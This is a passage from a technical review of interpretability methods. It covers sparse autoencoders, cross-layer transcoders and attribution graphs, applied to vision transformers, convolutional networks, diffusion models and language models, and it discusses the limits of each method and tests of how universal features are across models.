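The dictionary also split one of the units that respond to curves in two orientations. Of the three resulting features, two responded to one orientation each and the third still responded to both. To find out whether the third was a mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger, as would be expected if the unit stores two separate features. The result also shows that the features found depend on λ, which the researcher chooses, and nobody has an independent way to decide which value is right.

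Each layer of InceptionV1 after the first few has several branches with different filter sizes. In Gorton's dictionary for all the branches of mixed3b, many features were spread over several branches, so a dictionary for one branch will miss some features. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. Gorton had earlier fitted dictionaries to single branches to save computation, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filters suited it best. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers, which a dictionary for one layer could miss.

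Gorton describes the work as a very early report and supports its claims with examples rather than a systematic test. The main results also stop several layers before unit 4e:55. They show that a dictionary can find features in a convolutional network that are not apparent from its individual units, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What DINOv2 represents

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a dictionary of 32,000 features to the vision transformer DINOv2. The model represents each image as 261 tokens: 256 patches, a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens not tied to any part of the image. The dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations with only eight features active per token.

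They then asked which features matter for different tasks. A linear classifier with weights V computes its scores as Vx. Replacing x with its reconstruction Dz gives VDz, so the matrix VD contains the weight of each feature in each score. Multiplying these weights by the features' average strengths measures their importance. Classification used a wide range of features, while segmentation, which divides a picture into its objects, used a narrower range. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed outlines.

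For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from the images, for example by blurring away the shadows. The features important for this task formed three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shading and changes in fine detail. The last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. Hundreds of features were active only on the registers, and the ones the researchers inspected concerned the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur or the type of lens. Only one feature was active on the class token alone.

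The most important features for classification usually included one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature. For pictures of rabbits, it is active on many patches but not on the rabbit. This activation disappears when the rabbit is removed from the picture, so the feature isn't a background detector. A map of where it is active would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

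### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Attention makes such cases possible because it lets a patch receive information from anywhere in the image. Suppose one patch shows spilled pills and carries a signal, and another shows only floor. If attention gives the pills patch a weight of 0.6 when updating the floor patch, but only 0.2 when updating the pills patch itself, the block adds three times as much of the signal to the floor patch as to the pills patch. A feature that responds to this signal will be most active on the patch of bare floor.

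Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe such a feature, which they call "Despair", in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. In their example, the feature is most active on a patch of background, but a heap of spilled pills causes the activation, which also depends on a frowning face in the picture. Looking only at the most active patches would not reveal this.

To find the cause, their method starts from the feature's strength at one token and works backwards through the encoder and the transformer. At each step, it divides the credit for the result among the inputs, using a rule adapted to attention. This gives every patch of the original image a score. They test the scores by starting with a blank image and inserting patches, highest score first. If the scores are right, a few patches should bring the feature back. Across the layers, this worked much better than inserting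 the patches where the feature had been most active.

Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP vision transformer and counted those whose most active patches did not match their causes. Few features were mismatched before layer 9, and all of these were active only on the class token. At layer 22, about 14% were mismatched, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way if the 100 features are typical. The group judged the matches by hand. Even late in the network, most features were still active near their causes. The exceptions tended to be abstract features, such as "three" or "knight in armour", which matter most to claims about high levels of a hierarchy.

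The insertion test also has a weakness, because a few patches on a blank background do not look like a photograph, so the network may process them unusually. It is still stronger evidence than an activity map, since it changes the image and measures the effect.

### Categories in the later layers

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for a hierarchy of categories in a 40-layer DINOv2 by fitting a dictionary to the class token at every layer. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. For each feature, they found the ImageNet classes that activate it and the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of classes in that category that activate it. For example, a feature active for five classes in a category of six has a coverage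 of 5/6.

| Directions tested | Number | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Dictionary features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

At layer 24 of DINOv2, a vision transformer, most features were active either for a single class or for many unrelated ones. At layer 36, the features included 90 that each exactly matched a category of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays together. Because DINOv2 was not given these categories, this is some of the most direct evidence that later layers of a vision transformer group classes into broader categories.

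However, only about one feature in a thousand passed the stricter threshold, partly because a single stray class can ruin a feature's score. If a whale feature also responded to kettles, the smallest category containing both might include hundreds of classes. The results also cover only the class token, which held almost no information in the early layers. The change between layers 24 and 36 may partly reflect when the class token collects information that was already in the patches.

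A dictionary can also leave out things that the network represents. Olson and colleagues trained one linear classifier on DINOv2's final activations and another on the dictionary's features. The classifier trained on features was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (83.8% against 83.2%), but much less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes (66.3% against 75.2%). They had trained the dictionary only on photographs, so it may have left out features that are useful mainly for other kinds of pictures.

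### How features move during training

The same approach can track features through training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. They saved copies of the network during training and fitted a dictionary of 960 features to the class token at many combinations of layer and epoch.

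Two features count as similar if they rank the test images in a similar order. To find a feature in another layer or epoch, the researchers applied its original encoder to the activations there, searched that layer's own dictionary for the best match, and kept the higher of the two scores. At each epoch, a feature's position is the average of the layers where its score is high. If a feature first appears in layers 6 to 8 and later in layers 4 to 6, with equal scores throughout, its position moves from 7 to 5. A change of more than one layer counts as migration.

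Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. No more than about 4% of the features at any starting point moved to deeper layers. Most of the movement happened early in training, and where it was strongest, features moved about 2.5 layers earlier on average. The deeper layers also stabilized sooner than the earlier ones.

This differs from the theory of layer-by-layer training, in which the bottom layer finishes first. A network may first learn a useful feature in a late layer and then learn to compute it in an earlier one, so that later layers can build on it. But Järve and colleagues did not test whether later features use the ones that moved. Their measure also cannot distinguish a feature that moves from two different features that respond to much the same images. Taking the best match among hundreds of candidates makes such false matches more likely. They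 also studied only the class token and did not repeat the training from different random starts.

Features also became more specific to single classes. At epoch 1, 70 of the 825 features examined (8%) were class-specific, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. The final share probably depends on dictionary size, because a dictionary of 960 features cannot include one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

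### Dictionaries for random networks

A dictionary may find features that come from the data rather than from the model's training. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted dictionaries to the trained models and to copies with random weights. For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model described each feature based on text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other text activated the feature.

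The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random weights scored lower in the smallest. The scores were close to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

The reason may be that text is already sparse, since most words are rare. Suppose the input vectors are x = Fs, where the columns of F are directions and s is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WF)s. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. The calculation leaves out the network's non-linear steps, but in small experiments the data still looked sparse after passing through a random two-layer network.

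The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks were usually active on only one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. The average description score did not show this change. Heap and colleagues claim that a high score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained model, but not that they find nothing.

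Vision dictionaries need the same control because natural images are also sparse, and a few edges are often enough to describe a small patch. The random directions Olson and colleagues used are a weaker control because they are directions in a trained network.

### Reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must have found the right features. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and the correct sparsity.

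When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Two other designs failed in much the same way, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an autoencoder can ignore them without raising it much. If real networks are similar, dictionaries may be most reliable for features that researchers would have noticed anyway.

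The group also trained autoencoders on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, with part of each autoencoder kept at or near its random starting values. They compared these with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

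The results are a serious problem for these four measures, but they do not show that the features are random. In one of the partly random versions, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction could meet this limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the version with a completely fixed decoder, the encoder could still learn when to use each direction.

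### Making dictionaries more stable

If many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, the random starting weights may determine which one training finds. Fel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A researcher who traces the same computation through two such dictionaries could then get two different accounts of it.

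For their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues used an archetypal autoencoder, which is designed to keep dictionaries from changing between training runs. Every direction in the dictionary must be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to 1. To make this practical, they summarised the activations from 1.4 million images as 128,000 typical points and built the directions from those. This keeps directions out of regions where the network never produces activations, so two training runs have fewer ways to differ. They report that the method gives reproducible dictionaries. As with stable circuits, however, two runs could produce the same wrong features.

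Another weakness is that the encoder computes all the strengths in one step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works reliably only if the directions overlap little. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0). The dot products with the two directions give strengths of 1 and 0.8. Adding the directions scaled by these strengths gives (1.64, 0.48), which is far from the original activation. A trained encoder can correct some of this error with its own weights and thresholds, but related features in a hierarchy are likely to overlap. In the earlier example, the combined features for dogs and cats have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "animal".

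Costa and colleagues instead use matching pursuit, an older method that picks one feature at a time. It chooses the direction that fits the activation best, subtracts that feature's contribution, and fits the next direction to what is left. In the example, it would choose (1, 0) at strength 1, leaving no remainder. They tested this mainly on images of handwritten digits. With ten features per image, the new method kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the ordinary autoencoders levelled off. It tended to choose a rough shape of the whole digit first and then add pen strokes. That order comes from the method, which picks the largest contribution first, so it would not show that a network builds digits in the same order.

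### Directions or regions

A better encoder would not help if features are not directions. Fel and colleagues found several signs that DINOv2 does not fit the usual assumption that features are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. Three features, which encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom, were active across the whole dataset. Many directions overlapped more than random ones would. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts.

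One proposal is that a token is a sum of several mixtures. A token from a picture of a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" in a mixture of animals, "brown" in a mixture of colours and "fluffy" in a mixture of textures. Attention is consistent with this proposal, since each head computes a weighted average and the heads' outputs are added together. A feature would then be a region around a typical example instead of a direction. Moving a token far enough along the rabbit direction would take it out of the region, whereas a sparse autoencoder places no upper limit on a feature's strength.

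The evidence that features are regions is indirect. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between directions could come from the autoencoder, which may use more of its dictionary where the activations vary most. The argument from attention also leaves out the MLP blocks, which add to the same tokens without averaging anything. The idea can be tested, however. If features are regions, strengthening one beyond its natural range should stop producing more of the same effect, which would not happen with a single direction.

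## Tracing features through the layers of transformers

A sparse autoencoder lists the features in one layer, but it does not show how the network computed them. In InceptionV1, researchers could read this from the grids of weights between units. In a transformer, attention weights change with every input, so no fixed number describes the connection between a feature at one token and a feature at another.

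The residual stream further complicates tracing because it connects a feature directly to the features of all later layers. Within a single token, each connection has a fixed weight, equal to the dot product of the direction one feature writes to the stream and the direction the other reads from it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) computed these weights for a feature that makes a language model name a game. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

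The researchers attribute the connections between unrelated features to interference between the overlapping directions of millions of features. Two features that never occur on the same input can have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect. Favouring pairs that often occur together removed many of these connections. However, it would also hide cases in which one feature reliably suppresses another, because those two are never active together.

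An attribution graph avoids much of this by describing the computation for a single input. The attention weights are then known numbers, and the graph can leave out features that are inactive on that input.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

Tracing features through a transformer also requires interpreting its MLP blocks, where thousands of units, each with its own non-linearity, separate the features before the block from those after it. A transcoder replaces these units with sparse features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream, applies one threshold and writes another direction back.

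Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The rows of E_ℓ are the directions that the features read, and the columns of each D are the directions they write. Training reduces the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

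The group trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised prediction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

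The researchers then replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model disagreed with the original half the time, so it cannot explain the original without some correction.

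### Building the graph

The correction applies to one prompt at a time. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then build a local replacement model, in which the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation stay frozen at their recorded values. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences become error nodes in the graph, which can influence later features, but the graph does not show what causes them.

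The local replacement model is constructed to reproduce the original model's activations and output exactly on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Freezing makes everything between two features linear so that contributions can be added up.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the features active at each token, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. For an edge from a feature s to a later feature t, the contribution is

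A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t)

Here a_s is the strength of s, d_(s,ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J_ℓ gives the combined effect of the frozen attention and normalisation on a vector passing from layer ℓ to t. The sum covers the layers from s up to the last one before t.

Suppose s has a strength of 2 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) at a single layer, and t reads the direction (1, 0). If nothing changes the vector on the way, s contributes 2 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1.2 to t. If t is at a later token, s can reach it only through attention. A head that gives the earlier token a weight of 0.5 and swaps the two coordinates delivers (0.4, 0.3) for each unit of strength, so s contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

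A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. If feature t received 1.2 from feature s, −0.5 from another feature and 0.3 from an error node, its value would be 1.0. Negative edges therefore show inhibition, as negative weights do in a convolutional network.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are the entries of

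B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, the first has an influence of 0.2 on the output through that path. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it, then group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. They test the resulting explanation by changing a group's activations in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

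### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. Some features represent the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for a sum of around 92. Others represent only the last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 9 both feed a feature for that combination, which supports sums ending in 5. The paths combine near the end of the network to produce 95.

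Ameisen and colleagues also show why the network needs the intermediate feature for "6 and 9". Suppose a feature detected sums of 5 directly from the features for the two numbers. Its value before the threshold would be f(x) + g(y), with one term for each number. The values for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3), and so do the values for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two values are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum. The network therefore has to compute specific combinations before sums, and this is one of the few cases where a level of a hierarchy is provably necessary.

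The intervention results mostly matched the graph. Reversing the sign of the last-digit features disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact, and reversing the low-precision features did the opposite. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation into paths more strongly than any exact account of the arithmetic.

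For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either path greatly changed the answer but had much less effect on the other path. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including planning, refusals and hallucinations. In one circuit, features for known people suppress features that would make the model say it can't answer. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations have since collaborated to replicate and extend the work, and Anthropic has released tools for tracing circuits in small open models.

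These graphs are better evidence for composition than measurements of whole layers because they show the specific intermediate results. But a cross-layer transcoder may hide refinement. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with one transcoder per layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1, since a feature there can write to all later layers. The resulting graph is easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break the chain. In the original model, however, Copenhagen and Denmark features may strengthen each other over many layers, which the shorter graph would not show. The number of steps in such a graph is therefore a poor measure of how many layers the network uses.

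### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two 12-layer vision transformers from CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which split images into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. The transcoders explained most of the variance in the MLP outputs, with the average R² across layers mostly between 0.89 and 0.95. In one ViT-B/32 experiment, R² was highest in the first and last layers, at 0.96 or more, and fell to about 0.86 in the later middle layers.

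Good predictions for each layer did not guarantee that the substitute worked as a whole. The following table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32, in percent, after replacing different parts of it. The models had to match images to class names without further training:

| What the transcoders replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All 12 MLP blocks, class token only | 61.7 | 43.4 | 80.9 |
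| Last five MLP blocks, all tokens | 62.1 | 43.1 | 80.4 |
| All 12 MLP blocks, all tokens | 51.1 | 39.1 | 68.9 |
| The same, with separate transcoders per layer | 53.9 | 39.5 | 70.1 |

Replacement fails when it includes the patch tokens in early layers, because each block's input then contains errors from earlier blocks. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy in the corresponding test, falling from 84.3% to 80.9% on ImageNet-100. Separate transcoders did slightly better here than ones connected across layers on all three datasets. The replacement is therefore least reliable for the early patch computations, which matter most for studying feature hierarchies because that is where edges should be combined into larger patterns.

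The class token result is limited evidence for the transcoders, because the original MLP blocks still processed all the patches and the class token could collect their outputs through attention. A useful comparison would be to remove the class token's MLP outputs altogether. If accuracy still held, little could be concluded about the transcoders from the original result.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the transcoders to divide the credit for each MLP output among the layers. If layer i contributes the vector c_i to the predicted output ŷ, its score is (c_i · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖². For example, contributions of (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) add up to (2, 0) and have scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Each layer's own features received most of the credit for patch tokens, while the credit for the class token was spread over many layers, including early ones.

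This difference is plausible, since the class token is used to summarise the image. But a high score for an early layer shows only that its features help to predict the later output. The real MLP block in layer 12 takes its input from the stream at layer 12. If the stream still carries information from layer 3, a transcoder can use the layer 3 features to predict the output even if the layers in between have reworked that information.

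To test the scores, the researchers replaced the last layer's MLP output with part of its reconstruction. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers preserved accuracy (80.6%), while removing just the highest-scoring layer lowered it to 74.9%. On COCO, removing the highest-scoring layer made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.0% with only the top four layers and 59.7% without the top one, compared with 61.3% for the full reconstruction. The claim that four layers are enough therefore holds for two of the three datasets. It also applies only to the final MLP output, because the other eleven blocks ran unchanged and their outputs still reached the classifier through the residual stream.

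So far, this work divides credit among layers but does not trace individual features. The researchers leave it to future work to include attention and to follow visual features from early layers to abstract concepts.

### Models that combine images and text

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* comes closer to a full attribution graph. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B-it, which answers questions about pictures. A vision transformer turns the picture into 4,096 patch tokens, which the model pools into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes the image tokens together with the text. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer of the language model on a mixture of text, captioned images and questions about images.

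The graphs use the same edge formula, with one write direction per feature, and also include error nodes. Labeling the features takes an extra step because an image token is just a vector, whereas a text feature's meaning is often apparent from the words that activate it. Yang and colleagues therefore trace attention back through the vision transformer to see which parts of the picture each image token draws on, and human experts use the resulting maps to interpret the features.

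Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers. Their case studies include visual arithmetic and a link between Mars and space shuttles. However, their graphs begin with the image tokens, so they leave out the vision transformer, where the model would have to combine edges and parts into objects. They also intervened on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks and judged the changes by inspection. Such a test can show that a feature matters in the substitute model, but the original might respond differently.

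Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied the method to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from text. They mainly used a version that removes noise in four steps. In its first 19 blocks, text and image tokens have separate MLPs and influence each other only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each kind of token in 16 of these 19 blocks and gave each transcoder the current denoising step as an extra input. Each graph explains how strongly one feature, such as a feature for cat eyes, activates at one position and one step, rather than explaining the whole picture.

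In graphs built for 20 image features at all four steps, the share of contributions from text tokens fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Earlier studies had suggested that the text matters most at the beginning, but here an intervention also supported the result from the graphs. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

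The most careful test concerns unusual colours. The model often paints a "white stop sign" red, and the graph for a red feature in the image tokens shows why. Text features that associate stop signs with red contribute positively, those for white contribute negatively, and the positive side wins. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three text features and compared different ways of choosing these three. They used eight prompts and 30 pictures per prompt, and a person judged each picture without knowing which method had produced it:

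| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| With three that are often active alongside it | 77% | 22% |
| With three chosen from the graph | 82% | 14% |

The graph identified features that matter, since using them worked clearly better than using the red feature alone. Features selected by simple co-occurrence worked nearly as well, and the difference of five percentage points was not statistically significant, although the features from the graph destroyed the object less often.

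All of these interventions were extreme, because the researchers multiplied each feature's strength by −80, while transcoder features in the unmodified model are never negative. The results show that the features can affect the colour, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features do so at ordinary strengths.

A text feature that is active on the word "dog" has many negative edges to cat features, a result that would have been hard to find from activations alone. Suppressing the dog features in dog prompts produced a cat in only one of 36 pictures, and reversing the feature that holds back cats produced none. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of the pictures. The combined test used weaker changes than the separate ones, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that inhibition between categories matters in this transformer too.

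### Where a probe's information comes from

The target of an attribution graph can be any number that depends linearly on the residual stream, including the score of a linear probe, and doesn't have to be an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses a probe's score as the target to trace how information that the probe can read gets into a layer. In the edge formula, the probe's direction θ replaces the direction that the target feature reads.

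Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without changing any of the predicted tokens. Removing the features found only in the token graph changed the predicted token every time but barely affected the score.

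The model had features that represented the toxicity of these prompts, but its next word did not depend on those features. It could still use them for later words, which this test does not measure.

The separation was less clean for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's features lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the predicted tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, removal had almost no effect on the score, so at least in that case, the graph did not identify features that the probe depended on.

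Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of the graphs predicts how accurate a probe is at a given layer. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few strong features supplied most of the influence. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based only on the layer's depth. However, the researchers tested the prediction on new layers for the same four concepts, so it might not work for a concept missing from the training data.

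### Tests of the substitute model

All of these graphs describe a substitute for the original model, and a substitute can match the original's output while computing it differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. To test their substitute, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features, as calculated from the graph, with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72.

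They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly with each further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for connections between nearby layers than for paths through the whole network, although researchers need long paths to trace a hierarchy.

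The interventions in the case studies tested the graphs' predictions only coarsely. A graph predicts how much each later feature will change at each layer. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They then checked only whether later features went up or down.

Freezing attention causes a different gap, because the graph then can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt", the model can predict "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not why attention went there, which is the whole mechanism in this case. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that information from option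 B led to the answer "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention frozen during their interventions, so those experiments couldn't explain the attention either.

This matters a great deal for vision transformers, where information moves between patches only through attention. Suppose a patch with an eye and a patch with a snout both contribute to a dog-face feature. A graph could show both contributions, but not whether the model attended to the snout because it had detected an eye nearby. If so, the attention weights would encode the spatial relation between the parts, and the graph would not show it.

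Error nodes and pruning remove further parts of the computation. With a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on one prompt's output back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. With separate transcoders, they could trace 37%. Unusual inputs and image tokens are harder to trace than ordinary text. When a request was written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph did not show why the model refused. In the diffusion transformer, the features in a pruned graph for an image feature accounted for only 46% of the target's value, excluding constant terms, and error nodes accounted for 30%. In graphs for text features, the share from features was 84%.

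A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity is important. To find the features that make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer, researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Tracing features in image models probably requires similar comparisons. If a transformer had InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads, a photograph of a left-facing dog would inhibit the right-facing features, and the graph for that photograph would show neither those features nor their inhibition.

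## Which interpretability methods carry over between architectures

A search for InceptionV1's dog-head circuit in a transformer could fail because the transformer hasn't learned those features or because the methods that worked on InceptionV1 don't work on a transformer. The first possibility concerns universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models might carry over to much larger ones.

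In 2020, the evidence for universality was a few early-layer features found in a handful of convolutional networks. Researchers have since automated the search for matching features, so they can count shared features instead of picking examples.

### Units that match across models

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches units in eight image models: three ResNets, two vision transformers and three image generators. The researchers produced 1,600 pictures with a generator and ran them through the other models. For each pair of units, they resized the two activation maps to the same size and computed the Pearson correlation over all pictures and positions, which measures how closely the two activations rise and fall together. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches, and counted a generator unit as shared if it had a partner in every recognition model.

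They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, contours and shading, so some features form in both convolutional networks and transformers. But a ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 channels, so the shared units are probably a small minority even if several units represent each concept.

The method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected that the partly finished picture determines the outcome of each denoising step more than any single unit does. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by using one-step diffusion transformers. They matched units between these and vision transformers of up to 5 billion parameters, and between language models of up to 30 billion parameters. This time, two units counted as a match only if each was the other's closest.

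Language models may split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers compared activations only over spans of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. If one model encoded "unhappy" as a single token and the other as "un" and "happy", they averaged the second model's activations over both tokens. For images, they resampled the patch grids to a common size.

In both language and vision, the number of shared units grew roughly as N^α, where N is the number of units in a model and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%.

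Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. They assume that a network's r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β above 1, and that the network can keep only a limited number of features separate. The number of features with their own unit then grows as N^(1/β), so α = 0.6 would mean a β of about 1.7. The remaining features share units, and each network can mix them differently, which makes them hard to match across networks.

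If this is right, shared units should become more selective as models grow, and other units less selective. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, a language model that can view images, whether the 20 pictures that most activated a unit had one feature in common. The proportion of units with a single meaning rose with model size for shared units and fell for the rest. In a separate test of its reliability, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79% accuracy which new pictures would activate a unit, compared with 50% for guessing, so its judgments are usable but far from perfect.

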